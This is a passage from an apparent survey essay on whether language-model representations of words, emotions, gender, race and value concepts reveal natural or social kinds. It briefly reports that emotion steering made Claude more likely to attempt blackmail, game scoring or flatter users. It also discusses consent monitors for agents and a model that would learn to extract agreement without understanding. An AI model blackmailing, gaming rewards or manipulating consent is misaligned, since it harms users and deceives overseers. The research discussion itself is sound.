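Lewis and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in sampling and measurement. They drew 10,000 words from across the vocabulary and compared all pairs, while the earlier study used a much shorter list of words from 21 domains and looked only at near neighbours. Their explanation is plausible, but their account of repeating the earlier analysis is confusing. They describe a small "negative relationship" between concreteness and alignment that grows with more words and comparisons. This would contradict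 their main result, so "negative" is probably a mistake.

Topic also predicted similarity between languages better than concreteness did. When the researchers grouped words by meaning, such as foods or religious words, the distances between words in the same group were more consistent across languages than the distances between words in different groups. In the learners' essays, this gap was more than twice as large as the gap for groups based on concreteness. For example, the words grouped with "sacred" tend to be similar across languages, while the distance between religion and astronomy tends to vary.

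These findings are not quite about natural kinds, since hammers and banknotes are as concrete as tigers. Even for 22 very basic words, such as "water" and "sun", Lewis and colleagues found moderate differences between languages, and for 20 of them the differences grew with geographical distance.

### Newer models, opposite rankings

Two studies from late 2026 used multilingual models and reached nearly opposite conclusions about nature. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) examined a Meta translation model using 135 languages and 101 concepts from the Swadesh list, a standard list of basic vocabulary. The study put each word into the English sentence frame "I saw a … near the river", took the word's activation, and averaged the cosine similarity between activations over all pairs of languages. The overall average was 0.58.

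| Category | Average cosine | Spread between words |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Nature | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Animals | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Body parts | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Actions | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Pronouns | 0.45 | 0.08 |

The ranking of concepts was much the same when the model saw each word alone, so it does not seem to depend on the English frame, which suits nouns. The spread of scores is a bigger problem for the prediction, because the highest and lowest of all 101 concepts, "night" (0.91) and "louse" (0.12), both belong to the natural world. Mathewson suggests that "louse" scored low because it is rare in modern text, and "bark" and "fly" because each has two meanings in English.

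Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, compared 196 basic concepts across 81 languages in two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R. They ranked the distances between all pairs of concepts in each language and measured how much the rankings differed between languages, on a scale where 0 means identical, 1 unrelated and 2 reversed. "Socio-Cultural" concepts scored 0.874 in mBERT and 0.922 in XLM-R, while "Nature & Motion" concepts scored 0.924 and 0.977. The social concepts therefore seem to keep their relative positions slightly more consistently across languages.

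The group labels are misleading, however, so the contrast is weak evidence about natural and social kinds. The Socio-Cultural group consists of properties, evaluations, colours, times, actions, man-made things and numerals, with examples such as "green", "sharp" and "four". Words for relatives are in a separate group called "Biological Core". Nature & Motion combines animals and plants with verbs of movement, which also aligned poorly in the study by Thompson and colleagues.

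The agreement was also very weak everywhere. Subtracting the scores from 1 gives average rank correlations of 0.13 and 0.08 in mBERT, and 0.08 and 0.02 in XLM-R. Wang and colleagues showed that even these were higher than the correlations for randomly shuffled labels, but a model may not represent a word well when given it without a sentence.

Word lists, measures and models each explain part of the conflict:

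| Study | Vectors | Aligned best | Aligned worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | one model per language | numbers, times, relatives | verbs, conjunctions, prepositions |
| Lewis and colleagues | one model per language | concrete words | abstract words |
| Mathewson | one translation model | people, nature | pronouns |
| Wang and colleagues | two multilingual models | properties, colours, times, numerals | nature and motion |

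Training probably matters most for Mathewson's result. A translation model learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, which strongly pushes "rain" and its translations towards the same place. Mathewson also measures something different, since two words can lie close together in a shared space while their neighbours are in a different order. Whether "nature" ranks above or below other categories then depends partly on what else is in the list, such as numerals, and on whether verbs of motion count as nature.

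### The same vectors, three answers

*Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, by Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) at Beijing Normal University and Peking University, shows most clearly how the choice of measure alone affects the measured similarity between languages. The researchers took one set of word vectors for 53 languages and described each word by its distances to a set of reference words. The average correlation between languages was about 0.32 when the reference words were the word's 100 nearest neighbours, about 0.40 when they were the whole word list, and about 0.56 when they were words for 13 dimensions that brain research has linked to meaning, such as colour, smell, number and emotion. Only 0.5 per cent of random groupings into 13 dimensions gave a correlation at least that high.

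How well a word aligns across languages depends on how alignment is measured, even for one set of vectors. The word for "rose" may have a similar relation to colour and smell in every language but quite different nearest neighbours.

Fu and colleagues also disagree with Thompson and colleagues about what drives the differences. In 29 languages with full data, similarity of climate was the best predictor, followed by linguistic history, and culture added nothing significant. Climate and culture are hard to separate, since climate affects what people can grow and herd. The measures also differ. Climate had no significant link with alignment based on nearest neighbours, the measure Thompson and colleagues used, once Fu and colleagues adjusted for the 13-dimension results.

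The climate finding suggests a flaw in the original prediction. Wind is moving air everywhere, but people in Cairo and Helsinki experience different winds. A natural kind can have the same nature worldwide while its local instances differ, so the words for it may diverge across languages for natural reasons.

Speakers of different languages seem to differ less than their texts do. Fu and colleagues had 253 speakers of eight languages rate 207 basic concepts on the 13 dimensions. A pattern common to all participants accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance, and differences between languages for only 4 per cent. The list was again basic vocabulary, with few disputed categories.

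### Structure, frequency and the measure

Thompson and colleagues think that words for numbers and relatives align well because they belong to tightly organised systems. A few distinctions, such as sex and generation, define most close relatives. If two languages both count in tens, the relation between "five" and "ten" is almost certain to be the same in both. Irregular number words support this explanation. Danish builds some of its number words on twenties (its word for 60 means "three twenties"), and these aligned slightly less well with other languages than the regular ones did.

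Part of the advantage may come from the correlation itself. Suppose that a word's similarities to its neighbours vary by a standard deviation of s in a way that both languages share, and that each language adds its own independent variation of n. The expected correlation is then

r = s² / (s² + n²)

Some neighbours of "five" are other numbers and very close to it, while others are far away, so s is large. If s is 0.2 and n is 0.1, r is 0.8. The neighbours of "feather" may all be moderately similar to it. If s is 0.05 and n is still 0.1, r is only 0.2. "Five" therefore seems more universal than "feather", even though the languages differ by the same amount on both words. The same effect could make concrete words seem more universal in the study by Lewis and colleagues, if concrete words divide into groups such as foods, tools and animals more sharply than abstract words divide into any groups.

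Internal structure helps a category keep its place across languages only if the languages share that structure. Pronouns form a small, tidy system in most languages, but they did worst in the translation model. These systems differ between languages. Some have separate words for "we" that includes the listener and "we" that doesn't, and in some the choice of pronoun depends on the listener's rank.

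Frequency also matters, but less. In the 41 languages, words that were common in one language and rare in another aligned less well (correlation −0.20). Domain, part of speech, frequency and how crowded a word's neighbourhood is together explained 30 per cent of the variation in alignment. In the translation model, concrete nouns from the basic list aligned better than other concrete nouns such as "hammer" and "spider". This advantage disappeared once Mathewson allowed for the number of pieces into which the model splits each word, which tends to be lower for short, common words. But word length did not explain the differences between categories within the basic list, so frequency can't fully explain alignment.

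Shared structure fits these results better than naturalness does, but nobody seems to have tested the two against each other. That would take four groups of words matched for frequency:

| | Tightly organised | Loosely organised |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | chemical elements | feather, branch, puddle |
| Social | military ranks, weekdays | omen, taboo, good manners |

If structure matters most, the columns should differ more than the rows. Weekdays, which several models represent as a circle, would then be a poor guide to how models represent taboo.

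### Adding a second language to English

*Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) uses a different design and comes closest to directly comparing natural and cultural categories. The researchers asked whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English words. They trained 40 small models with the same architecture and training recipe. Some learned only English, and the others also learned Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

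For each pair of models, they used 3,000 common English words to find the best rotation, then tested 1,000 other English concepts, mostly cultural ones such as foods, festivals, laws and family roles. They scored each concept on 50 contrasts, including red and white, sacred and secular, and taboo and permissive. If u is the direction of a contrast, scaled to length 1, the disagreement about a concept is

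|x<sub>A</sub> · u<sub>A</sub> − x<sub>B</sub> · u<sub>B</sub>|

where x is the concept's position and A and B are the two models. A wedding dress might lie further towards red in a model that has also learned Chinese. Two English-only models also disagree if they start from different random settings, so the researchers subtracted that amount.

The remaining disagreement was modest but positive under all four ways of matching the models' training, and it was largest in the middle layers. It averaged 0.386 for activations, while two English-only models already disagreed by 2.26 or 3.20, depending on the length of training. The excess was therefore about 14 per cent. It was only 7 or 8 per cent when both models had seen the same amount of English, which is the fairer comparison.

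As a control, the researchers ran the same test on 100 common physical terms, including parts of the body. If the world anchors the meanings of these words, adding a second language should move the cultural terms but leave the physical ones roughly in place. All figures below measure disagreement beyond the English-only baseline. "Neighbours" compares each word's 25 nearest neighbours, and "structure" compares the cosines between all pairs of words.

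| | Cultural concepts | Physical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, 50 contrasts | 0.386 | 0.483 |
| Activations, neighbours | 0.015 | 0.165 |
| Activations, structure | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| Input vectors, 50 contrasts | 0.014 | 0.075 |
| Input vectors, neighbours | 0.029 | 0.328 |
| Input vectors, structure | 0.014 | 0.017 |

The physical terms moved more on five of the six measures. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a second language changes a model's representations generally, not just its cultural concepts. This is direct evidence against the prediction, but it does not show that physical words are less stable. The paper gives no margin of error for the physical terms. If each list supplied its own neighbours, 25 neighbours would be a quarter of the physical list and a fortieth of the cultural one, which makes those rows hard to compare. Most of the contrasts were also cultural, such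 as sacred versus secular, and it is unclear where a body part should lie on that scale.

The cultural list also contains odd phrases such as "extended mother" and "public democracy". The ten concepts with the most stable neighbours were all of this type, and "extended mother" may keep "extended father" as a neighbour only because they share a word. Such phrases could make the cultural list look more stable than it is. The models are also tiny by current standards, and roughly three-quarters of a concept's neighbours differed even between two English-only models.

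### Words that may have no match

*Language Unalignability*, by Hsieh and Lian (2026), argues that some concepts cannot, even in principle, be aligned across languages. Their examples include honorifics and the Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le*, which might be translated as "worked hard" or "good job". The phrase has several uses, which depend on who is speaking to whom and who owes what to whom.

They represent a word by its usage cloud, the set of activations it produces in many different sentences. A mapping from Mandarin to English should take the centre of the Mandarin cloud to the centre of the English one (the word match). It should also preserve the neighbourhood, so that uses close together in Mandarin stay close together in English, in the same order of nearness. A pair of words is unalignable if no mapping meets both conditions within a chosen tolerance.

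A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the uses of a Mandarin phrase differ in two independent ways, by whether the speaker is senior or junior and by whether the tone is grateful or sympathetic. The four combinations form the corners of a square, and each corner is furthest from the opposite one. If the uses of the English translation vary in only one way, they lie on a line. Four separate points on a line can't keep both pairs of opposite corners furthest from each other, because the two ends are furthest from each other and any point between them is furthest from one of the ends. This argument holds for clouds of points like these.

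But it proves less than it seems to. If the mapping may send a Mandarin use to any point in the space, shifting the whole cloud of Mandarin uses satisfies both conditions perfectly, and nothing is unalignable. The claim has force only if the mapping must send each Mandarin use to an actual English use. Even then, the conditions don't require paired uses to mean the same thing. The mapping could match a junior speaker's thanks with an English sentence about coal miners, as long as it preserved the pattern of nearness among uses.

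English uses are also unlikely to lie on a line. English speakers write differently when thanking a professor than when thanking a child, and a model's activation for "good job" depends on the words before it. We would need to measure whether the English cloud lacks the dimension of rank. Hsieh and Lian propose suitable measures, such as translating a set of sentences into English and back and checking whether the relations between the sentences survive, but they don't apply these measures to honorifics.

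In one small test, translation quality varied with language family and with how much data a language has, but not significantly with script. In a case study of Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan, nine models represented it as similar to certain other languages, and the similarity mostly followed the amount of text available in each language. Training only the neurons that seemed specific to a language worked no better than training random ones. Neither the translation test nor the Yami study compared honorifics with ordinary nouns.

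A natural kind could fail the same test. "Gold" covers a metal, a colour and a medal, and another language may divide these uses differently. The Hungarian word *hét* means both "seven" and "week", so even a number word can have a cloud with no exact match in English. To show that honorifics form a special class, someone would have to measure words such as "gold" and "dog" in the same way and find that they do better on the test.

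### Moving a concept between languages

All these comparisons are correlational, and a model might not use the similarities they find. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) intervened directly on EuroLLM-1.7B, a small European model, using a method called concept patching. They had the model translate "mill" between several pairs of languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian, and averaged the activations at the last piece of the word to be translated. They then asked it to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French and replaced the activation at the same position with that average. If the model answers *moulin*, the French for "mill", the average carried the concept without tying it to the languages it came from.

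In a test with 398 nouns, the model produced the inserted concept about as accurately as it translated the same concept normally, or more accurately, for most pairs of languages. The researchers tested the model at 26 stages of training and found shared concepts early on. The model used these concepts more reliably in languages that made up more of its training text.

Körner and colleagues checked answers by hand and found that patching sometimes raised the score by changing which sense of a word the model chose, or by making it translate a word instead of copying it. Some of the gains were therefore not improvements in translation. Without patching, the model translated the French *femme* as "woman" where the word list expected "wife", and copied *coin* into English unchanged, although it means "corner".

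Concept patching is much better evidence of a shared representation than similar neighbours are, because the inserted activation changes the answer. But averaging activations over languages keeps what the languages have in common and tends to cancel what is specific to each. A word could share enough meaning across languages for the model to pick the right translation and still be used very differently in each, as *xīnkǔ le* may be. The task also tests only whether the model produces the right word. A model could translate "taboo" correctly from Spanish to French without being able to tell which acts are taboo in Spain or France.

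The main results pool all the nouns, which include "sinner" and "wife" as well as "mill", so they don't show whether natural or social concepts move between languages more easily.

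## Emotion, gender and race as disputed cases

Almost everyone agrees that gold is a natural kind and money a social one, but people disagree about anger, gender and race. Researchers have looked for directions in neural networks that represent each of these three, and on the whole their results are better evidence about text and training than about the categories themselves. Finding one clean direction for anger in a language model, for example, would not necessarily show that anger is a real division in nature.

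### What kind of thing is anger?

Ekman (1992), in *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, holds that certain emotions evolved to deal with fundamental tasks of life. Each has its own signal, such as a facial expression, and its own physiology and typical causes. They also share features such as starting quickly, ending soon and arising involuntarily. On this view, anger existed before anybody had a word for it. Important early evidence came from studies in which people from different cultures recognised the same facial expressions. Van Heijst and colleagues (2023) report a consensus among theorists on at least five basic emotions: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust.

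Barrett (2006) argues in *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?* that the evidence is against emotions being natural kinds. People use the word "angry" for a driver who speeds up and shakes a fist, somebody who sits quietly seething in a boardroom, and a child who scowls and stomps. If anger is a natural kind, these episodes should share a distinctive pattern of bodily responses or a single mechanism that produces them. Barrett argues that researchers have found neither, and that people may be making an "error of arbitrary aggregation", grouping episodes that have no common cause. Constructionists such as Barrett think that people experience anger when they use learned concepts to interpret simpler ingredients. One ingredient is core affect, which is how pleasant a feeling is (valence) and how intense or activated it is (arousal).

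Defenders of basic emotions can reply that the person in the boardroom has the same anger mechanism as the driver but is holding back the response. On a third view, neither anger nor core affect is a natural kind, and scientists will have to split both into smaller categories. But everyone in this debate accepts that people call both the driver and the person in the boardroom angry, and a language model learns from what people write.

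### Emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic identified directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, reconstructed the method and applied it to two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. A model first writes short stories in which characters feel an emotion that the story never names. The average activation over these stories is a raw vector u. The researchers then find the main directions p<sub>k</sub> in which activations vary over a set of neutral texts, and subtract that part:

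v = u − Σ (u · p<sub>k</sub>) p<sub>k</sub>

This removes general features of prose and leaves something closer to the emotion. It doesn't require choosing an opposite for each emotion, although the choice of neutral texts still affects the result.

In Claude, the largest pattern of difference among the 171 emotion vectors correlated with people's ratings of valence at 0.81, and the second largest correlated with arousal at 0.66. Steering with the vectors changed the model's preferences and made it more likely to attempt blackmail or to game a task's scoring. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, report that the vectors also influenced sycophancy. By Freiesleben's standard, which requires a representation to play a role in what the network does, this is good evidence that Claude represents emotion concepts.

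The valence result held up in the smaller models, with correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. The arousal result was less robust. Its correlations peaked at 0.17 and 0.21 in the two models with stories written by Apertus, and at 0.45 and 0.41 with stories written by Gemma. The direction that best matched valence also changed from layer to layer, even where the overall arrangement of the emotions stayed much the same. Van der Ben and colleagues did no steering, but *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering a model along the two axes changed how often it refused requests and flattered users.

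These results probably don't favour Barrett's side, even though valence and arousal are the dimensions of core affect. The human ratings are ratings of words, and a model could learn from text alone that grief is unpleasant and bliss is pleasant, whatever happens in people's brains. The good-to-bad pattern also isn't specific to emotions, since it was also the largest pattern among the 1,036 pairs of concepts that Scherbakov and colleagues studied.

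A separate vector for anger does not favour Ekman's view that anger is one natural thing over the view that it is a concept writers have learned from each other. Writers would describe anger in consistent ways under either theory, so both predict the vector.

### Removing the gender direction

Researchers have searched for gender in this way longer than for any other disputed category. Some philosophers, including Haslanger, define gender by social position, while others tie it to biological sex. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked for gender in a word2vec embedding trained on Google News. They subtracted one vector from the other in each of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and found that a single direction, g, accounted for most of the variation in these differences.

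The embedding then generated pairs of words that differ roughly as "she" differs from "he", and ten American crowd workers judged each pair. Of the top 150 pairs, 72 were rated appropriate to gender by at least half the workers, and 29 were rated stereotypes by at least half. The appropriate pairs included queen and king, convent and monastery, and ovarian and prostate cancer. The stereotypes included sewing and carpentry, and nurse and surgeon. The direction from "he" to "she" therefore covers titles, religious institutions, anatomy and prejudice, without separating whatever biological and social parts gender may have.

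To remove the stereotypes, the researchers deleted the component along the gender direction g from every word that is not gendered by definition, and scaled the result back to length 1. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a word like "babysit" was equally close to both. The share of stereotyped pairs fell from 19 to 6 per cent, and the embedding did about as well as before on standard tests.

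Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender information remained after the removal. They took the 500 words with the strongest female association in the original embedding and the 500 with the strongest male association, and used an algorithm to sort them into two groups without labels. The groups matched the original associations for 99.9 per cent of the words before the removal and 92.5 per cent after it. After the removal, a classifier trained on 1,000 words correctly predicted the original association of 89 per cent of 4,000 others. A second method, which tries to confine gender to one coordinate during training, also left most of the information in place.

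The arithmetic makes this unsurprising. Across 327 occupations, the average size of the cosine with g was only 0.08. For a word with exactly that cosine, the removed part is 0.08², or 0.6 per cent, of the vector's squared length. Suppose that two words have a cosine of s with each other and of c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> with g. After the removal, their cosine is

(s − c<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub>) / √((1 − c<sub>1</sub>²)(1 − c<sub>2</sub>²))

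If "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.5 with each other and 0.3 with the gender direction g, removing g from both changes the cosine between them to 0.41/0.91, or about 0.45. Neither word is then closer to "she" than to "he", but they are nearly as close to each other as before.

This suggests a bundle. If g held everything the embedding had learned about which words go with women and which with men, deleting g would leave the algorithm with nothing to sort by, and it would match the old associations about half the time. It matched over 90 per cent of them, so the information must also lie in other directions. These probably represent topics, such as caring, clothes or sport, that writers associate more with one gender. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

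It doesn't follow that gender is only a bundle. The most strongly associated words include "bra" and "breastfeeding" on one side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the other, so the algorithm may have separated bodies and clothing from sport. The experiment also left out words that are gendered by definition, and g may represent the difference between a queen and a king well. Some indirect associations do depend on g. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67 per cent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to it.

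A natural kind would probably behave the same way. If someone deleted the direction from plants to animals, "hoof" would presumably still be close to "fur" and far from "petal". The leftover clusters are therefore evidence that stereotypes are spread over many directions, but not that gender is a social kind.

Newer studies have examined the same question in other models. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) fits a new gender direction at each training stage of a Dutch version of BERT, a language model, and reports that the model can ignore explicit gender cues. So a model may separate gendered words clearly without using that information when a sentence states someone's gender. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) compares gender associations with concreteness in 12 models. Its title describes a link between maleness and abstraction, which would mean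 that a gender direction can also reflect how concrete a word is.

### Race in admissions and hiring

Philosophers disagree about whether races are biological groups, social groups or groups that don't really exist. Interpretability researchers have mostly had the more practical aim of stopping race from influencing a model's decisions. The findings of two 2025 studies seem to conflict on whether models have a general representation of race.

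Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B invented applicants for universities and jobs, with names that suggested their race. They searched for a subspace R (a region made up of many directions) that carries race. If t is one applicant's activation and s is another's, the test is to replace t with

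t′ = P<sub>⊥</sub>t + Ps

where P keeps only the part of an activation inside R and P<sub>⊥</sub> keeps the rest. If R carries race, this swap should change the decision exactly when swapping the names in the prompt would. The two agreed in up to 85 per cent of cases in Gemma and 72 per cent in Llama.

The subspaces took up 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of Llama's 3,072, which is hard to call low-dimensional. However, the researchers chose the sizes that reduced bias best, and a smaller subspace might hold most of the information. A name can also suggest social class, so the subspaces may represent more than race.

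Replacing each applicant's representation in the race subspace with the average over all races reduced Gemma's bias score from 13.5 to 5.8 for admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring. The subspace from admissions also reduced bias in hiring. But when the same profile appeared as a bulleted list, the intervention cut Gemma's acceptance rate from about 41 to 4 per cent. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the intervention did little better than averaging the entire activation. A single representation of race should respond to both a name and a plain statement, so these failures suggest that Gemma uses a bundle of representations instead.

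Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had more success with a simpler method. In each layer, they built a contrast vector between Black and White candidates and rescaled it to get a direction u of length 1. They then moved every activation a to the midpoint, b, between the two groups:

a′ = a − (a · u − b)u

They did the same for gender. Realistic details about an employer had produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, usually in favour of Black and female candidates. The intervention reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every case and typically to under 1 point. The directions came from invented scenarios but worked on real résumés. They also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college.

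| | Nguyen and Tan | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Size of models | 2 to 3 billion parameters | 12 to 27 billion parameters |
| Races compared | four | two |
| What they changed | hundreds of dimensions in one layer | one direction for race in each layer |
| Where they changed it | end of the prompt | every word |

The college result is quite good evidence for unity, because a first name and the name of a college share no vocabulary. But the test is easier to pass than Nguyen and Tan's, because Karvonen and Marks needed only to stop race from affecting a decision, while Nguyen and Tan's swap had to replace one applicant's race with another's. Changing the activations for every word in every layer may also block racial information before it spreads to other directions. And unbiased decisions do not show that the rest of the activation is free of racial associations, as the history of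 the gender direction suggests. Karvonen and Marks say that the model may keep such associations. I think the larger models have a fairly general direction for Black and White, along with many correlates of race outside it.

Bias can also operate through another concept, such as expertise. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, built a direction for expertise from sentences typical of an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and sentences typical of a novice. Steering Gemma 2 2B along this direction raised the share of candidates it would hire from 50 to 75 per cent, and steering the other way lowered it to 25 per cent. They then measured how much a user's stated background shifted the expertise score. They report differences in the score by race and gender, without matching differences in the difficulty of the model's answers.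 However, they report no significant differences for race or gender in the caption to their main chart. The evidence is stronger for income, which also affected the answers.

### What training changes

Even a general direction for race would not have a fixed effect. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations. Models that had been further trained as assistants chose women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8 per cent more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than others. In ten pairs of models with and without this further training, the training increased the first two effects about fivefold and more than doubled the third.

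The researchers traced how each attribute contributed to the decision at each layer of Olmo-3-32B, an open model. Later training had changed these contributions very little in the early layers, but by the last layer it had shifted them in favour of women (+0.27) and Black candidates (+0.44) and against disabled candidates (−0.08). The training data mentioned disability less often than gender or race, and text advocating equality for disabled people was even rarer. This may explain the difference, though three groups are too few to establish it.

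Nothing about women, Black people or disabled people changed between the two versions of each model. The models also don't simply reproduce human behaviour. In earlier experiments, human employers gave Black applicants 32 per cent fewer positive responses than equally qualified White applicants, whereas the models do the opposite. Anyone using a model to learn about a social category therefore has to account for the developer's choices as well as the training text.

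### A word for plants and people

Categories can change too. *Disentangling language change* (Matthews, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2025) traces the French word *indigène* ("indigenous" or "native") through 210,305 sentences from books published between 1825 and 1950. The word can describe a plant, but it also became a legal category for people under French colonial rule. An 1870 decree gave French citizenship to some Algerian subjects on the basis of religion and ethnicity, and a separate legal code for those classed as *indigènes* began to develop in 1881.

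The researchers ran each sentence through CamemBERT, a modern French language model, and kept the activation for *indigène*. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents, of which eight could be active at a time. Latents for botanical uses became less common after 1875, while those for colonial law and administration became more common. One unexpected latent was for locally produced sugar, because French writers called beet sugar *indigène* to distinguish it from sugar from the colonies. The average activation hardly differed between periods, so comparing only averages would not have revealed these patterns.

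GPT-4o labelled the latents, and a smaller model checked each label against three sentences that activated the latent and three that didn't. The researchers counted 281 latents as highly interpretable. If the checker had guessed at random, it would have got all six sentences right for about 64 of the 4,096 latents. Most of the 281 labels are therefore probably sound, but some could have passed by chance. The periods also vary widely in size, from 4,942 sentences to 92,767.

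The study partly fits Hacking's idea that social kinds are moving targets. The law changed who counted as *indigène* and what that status entailed, and the latents reflect the growth of legal uses of the word. But Hacking's feedback requires people to respond to being classified, and presumably few of these sentences were written by people whom the law classed as *indigènes*. Changes in which books the library held or digitised could also explain some of the trend. Texts about gold would probably show a shift too, from coins to electronics, without any change in gold itself.

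The same modern network processed every sentence, so the model itself did not change. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, instead trained a small model only on 37 nineteenth-century novels by women, then used a sparse autoencoder to study themes such as marriage and class. Such a model can show what someone who read only those novels might learn about marriage. Jing, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *HistLens*, extend sparse autoencoders to several concepts and collections of text, which makes it easier to compare how different ideas change.

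### Witches and phlogiston

These cases raise a general objection to inferring the nature of a category from how a network represents it. A language model learns how people write about a category, and people can write about it in regular ways even if nothing belongs to it. Many eighteenth-century chemists explained burning, rusting and breathing as the release of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. Europeans wrote for centuries about witches who made pacts with the devil, although nobody ever made such a pact.

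A model could still have a unified representation of either. The representation could pass every test for unity if the model recognised a witch in a story that never uses the word, responded to tales in German as well as English, and wrote differently when researchers steered it towards witches. Models can also represent the weekdays tidily and use that representation to answer questions, although weekdays are purely a convention. A unified representation is therefore not evidence that a category is natural, or even that it has any members.

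Even for substances, a single direction in a model doesn't show that a category is one natural kind. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but both are called jade, and since most writers treat them alike, a model could easily have one direction for both. Llama 3.1 8B's directions also placed the dolphin among the fish, but that error is no reason to doubt that mammals are a natural kind.

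The objection is less damaging for social kinds, because what people say and do is part of what makes something a taboo or an omen. Witches are a mixed case. Nobody had the powers that the public definition required, so what Haslanger calls the manifest concept was empty. But many people had the social position of an accused witch, with terrible consequences, so the operative concept did apply to them. A model trained on court records might represent the operative concept quite accurately.

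The best reply to the objection uses independent data. Suppose one network learns only from text and another only from uncaptioned photographs, and both group the same things together. Habits of writing can't explain the second network's groups, so the agreement may come from the world. Photographs would presumably support the category of tigers but not phlogiston.

Some invented figures show how much this could add. Suppose that a unified representation in a text model appears for 90 per cent of natural kinds and 80 per cent of other categories. Someone who starts with even odds that a category is natural should then raise the probability only to

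0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53

Suppose that an image model also finds the category for 60 per cent of natural kinds but only 20 per cent of others. If the two results are independent once we know what sort of category it is, the probability becomes

(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.77

That is a gain, but it depends on the two networks being independent. People decide what to photograph, and a collection of pictures may contain many pointed hats because people have read about witches. Agreement can also come from a pattern that people made. Banknotes look alike because a mint prints them that way, so both networks would find that pattern. Magnetism is natural but hard to photograph, so disagreement between the networks would prove little.

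For emotions, the body would be a more useful second source. Researchers could record heart rate, skin temperature, voice and movement during ordinary life, train a network on the recordings without any emotion words, and then check whether its groups match what people call anger and fear. Ekman's theory predicts at least a rough match, allowing for people who hide what they feel, while Barrett's predicts that episodes of anger will be scattered among the groups. The recordings would have to include people who sit quietly through a meeting while angry as well as people who shake their fists, because a study that collected only textbook examples of anger would probably find a single kind whichever theory is right.

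## Locating value-laden concepts in a model

Developers may want to locate harm, fairness or consent inside a model, regardless of what kind of category each one is. They could use these representations for monitoring. For example, a detector could raise an alarm when the activations of an AI agent that manages someone's email suggest that it is acting without the owner's consent. Developers could also use them to specify a training goal, by rewarding a model for a high score on a consent direction instead of trying to write down every rule about consent.

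Neither use would work with a bundle of surface correlates in place of the concept. A monitor that relied on phrases such as "against her wishes" would miss an agent that quietly forwards a private letter, and it would flag a thriller about a kidnapping. Even a small rate of false alarms matters when violations are rare. Suppose that 100 of an agent's 100,000 actions lack consent, and that the monitor catches 95 of them but also flags 2 per cent of the others. It would raise 1,998 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 22 would be genuine, though people could at least check them.

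A goal built on a bundle is more dangerous because training reinforces whatever raises the score. Suppose a model can gain one point either by explaining a proposal to someone, which takes five minutes, or by getting them to click "I agree", which takes one. In ten minutes, it can earn two points by explaining or ten by collecting clicks. The direction may have worked well on ordinary text, where people who say they agree usually understand what they are agreeing to, but a model trained this way would learn to get people's agreement without their understanding.

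### Can the description be separated from the evaluation?

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), with examples such as treachery, brutality and courage. Thin concepts, such as good and right, evaluate something but barely describe it. A wrong act could be anything from fraud to murder, whereas a cruel act probably made somebody suffer.

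Philosophers disagree about whether a thick concept can be separated into a description and an evaluation. R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn thought it could. On their view, "cruel" combines a description, roughly "willingly causing suffering", with a negative evaluation, and someone who didn't share the evaluation could still use the description to pick out the same acts. Williams and John McDowell doubted this. A surgeon who sets a broken leg without anaesthetic because there is none willingly causes suffering but is not cruel, while leaving one child out of a party may be cruel. An outsider who didn't understand why these things matter to people might never learn to classify new cases. The claim that cruel acts form no recognisable pattern in purely descriptive terms is called shapelessness.

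Neither side was writing about neural networks, but their views suggest different results. If the parts are separable, the contrast vector for cruelty should be roughly

v = d + e

where d represents the description and e is an evaluative direction that cruelty shares with other bad things. A researcher could remove e from the activations and train a probe on what is left. It should still recognise unfamiliar cruel acts. If cruelty is shapeless, the probe should do well on acts like those in its training set and badly on others.

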